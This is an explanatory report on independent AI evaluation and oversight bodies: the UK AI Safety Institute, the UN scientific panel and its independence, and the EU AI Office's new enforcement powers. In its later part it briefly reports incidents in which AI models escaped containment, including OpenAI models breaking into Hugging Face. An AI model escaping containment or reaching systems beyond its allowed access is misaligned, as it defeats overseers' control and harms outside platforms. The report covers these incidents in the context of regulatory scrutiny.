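The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it in 2025. Manheim and colleagues note that the institute saw "publicly accountable evaluations of AI systems" as a key part of its mission. It therefore took on the testing half of the Comment's proposal, but as part of a government. It was not a regulator when it began, so its access depended on the developers' cooperation.

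The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts and a mandate to document where scientists agree and disagree. Tucker and colleagues accept that this work is useful but argue that the panel's preliminary report, which was out by July 2026, fails to show that the panel is independent of either industry or governments. The UN Secretary-General shortlists the panel's members and UN member states appoint them. The report names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their funding, and it includes no declarations of members' interests. It also warns that developers assess their own systems, yet relies heavily on developers' evidence to describe what AI can do.

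Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this proves capture. The critics include Virginia Dignum, who sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. They propose pooled funding, so that no single government pays for particular findings, and a standing committee on conflicts of interest. The auditing body proposed in the Comment would need similar safeguards even more urgently, because a company would stand to gain or lose money from each of its verdicts.

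The EU has gone furthest toward setting up such a body. Its scientific panel advises on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) introduced the panel's 60 members, who include Brundage, on 1 June. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, members may not work for a model provider or have a contract with one. The Commission publishes their declarations of interest, as Tucker and colleagues want the UN to do.

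The AI Office, a part of the Commission, has the legal power that the Comment's body would have lacked. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models, order corrective measures, have a model taken off the market and fine its provider. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The provision summarised in the European Commission's *Article 92* also lets it request access to a model's source code and appoint independent experts, who may come from the scientific panel, to evaluate the model. If the Commission appoints such experts, independent scientists will be testing models with deep access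 and a regulator's backing, which is most of what Bockting and colleagues asked for.

The known steps so far are more modest. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In the autumn, the scientific panel contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. One such incident became public in July, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

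The AI Office thus still depends largely on what developers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders that criticises this dependence in the law's most demanding obligations and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims. The evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

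The Commission has also opened a complaints channel where anyone can report a suspected breach of the rules that the AI Office enforces. The Comment proposed a similar portal, but for reporting biased or inaccurate answers, which may break no law. Apart from evaluation methods, the scientific panel's first topics are also far from the Comment's concerns: cyber risk; harmful manipulation and other social risks; chemical, biological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. The panel is therefore unlikely to consider a chatbot that gets one reference in thirty wrong.
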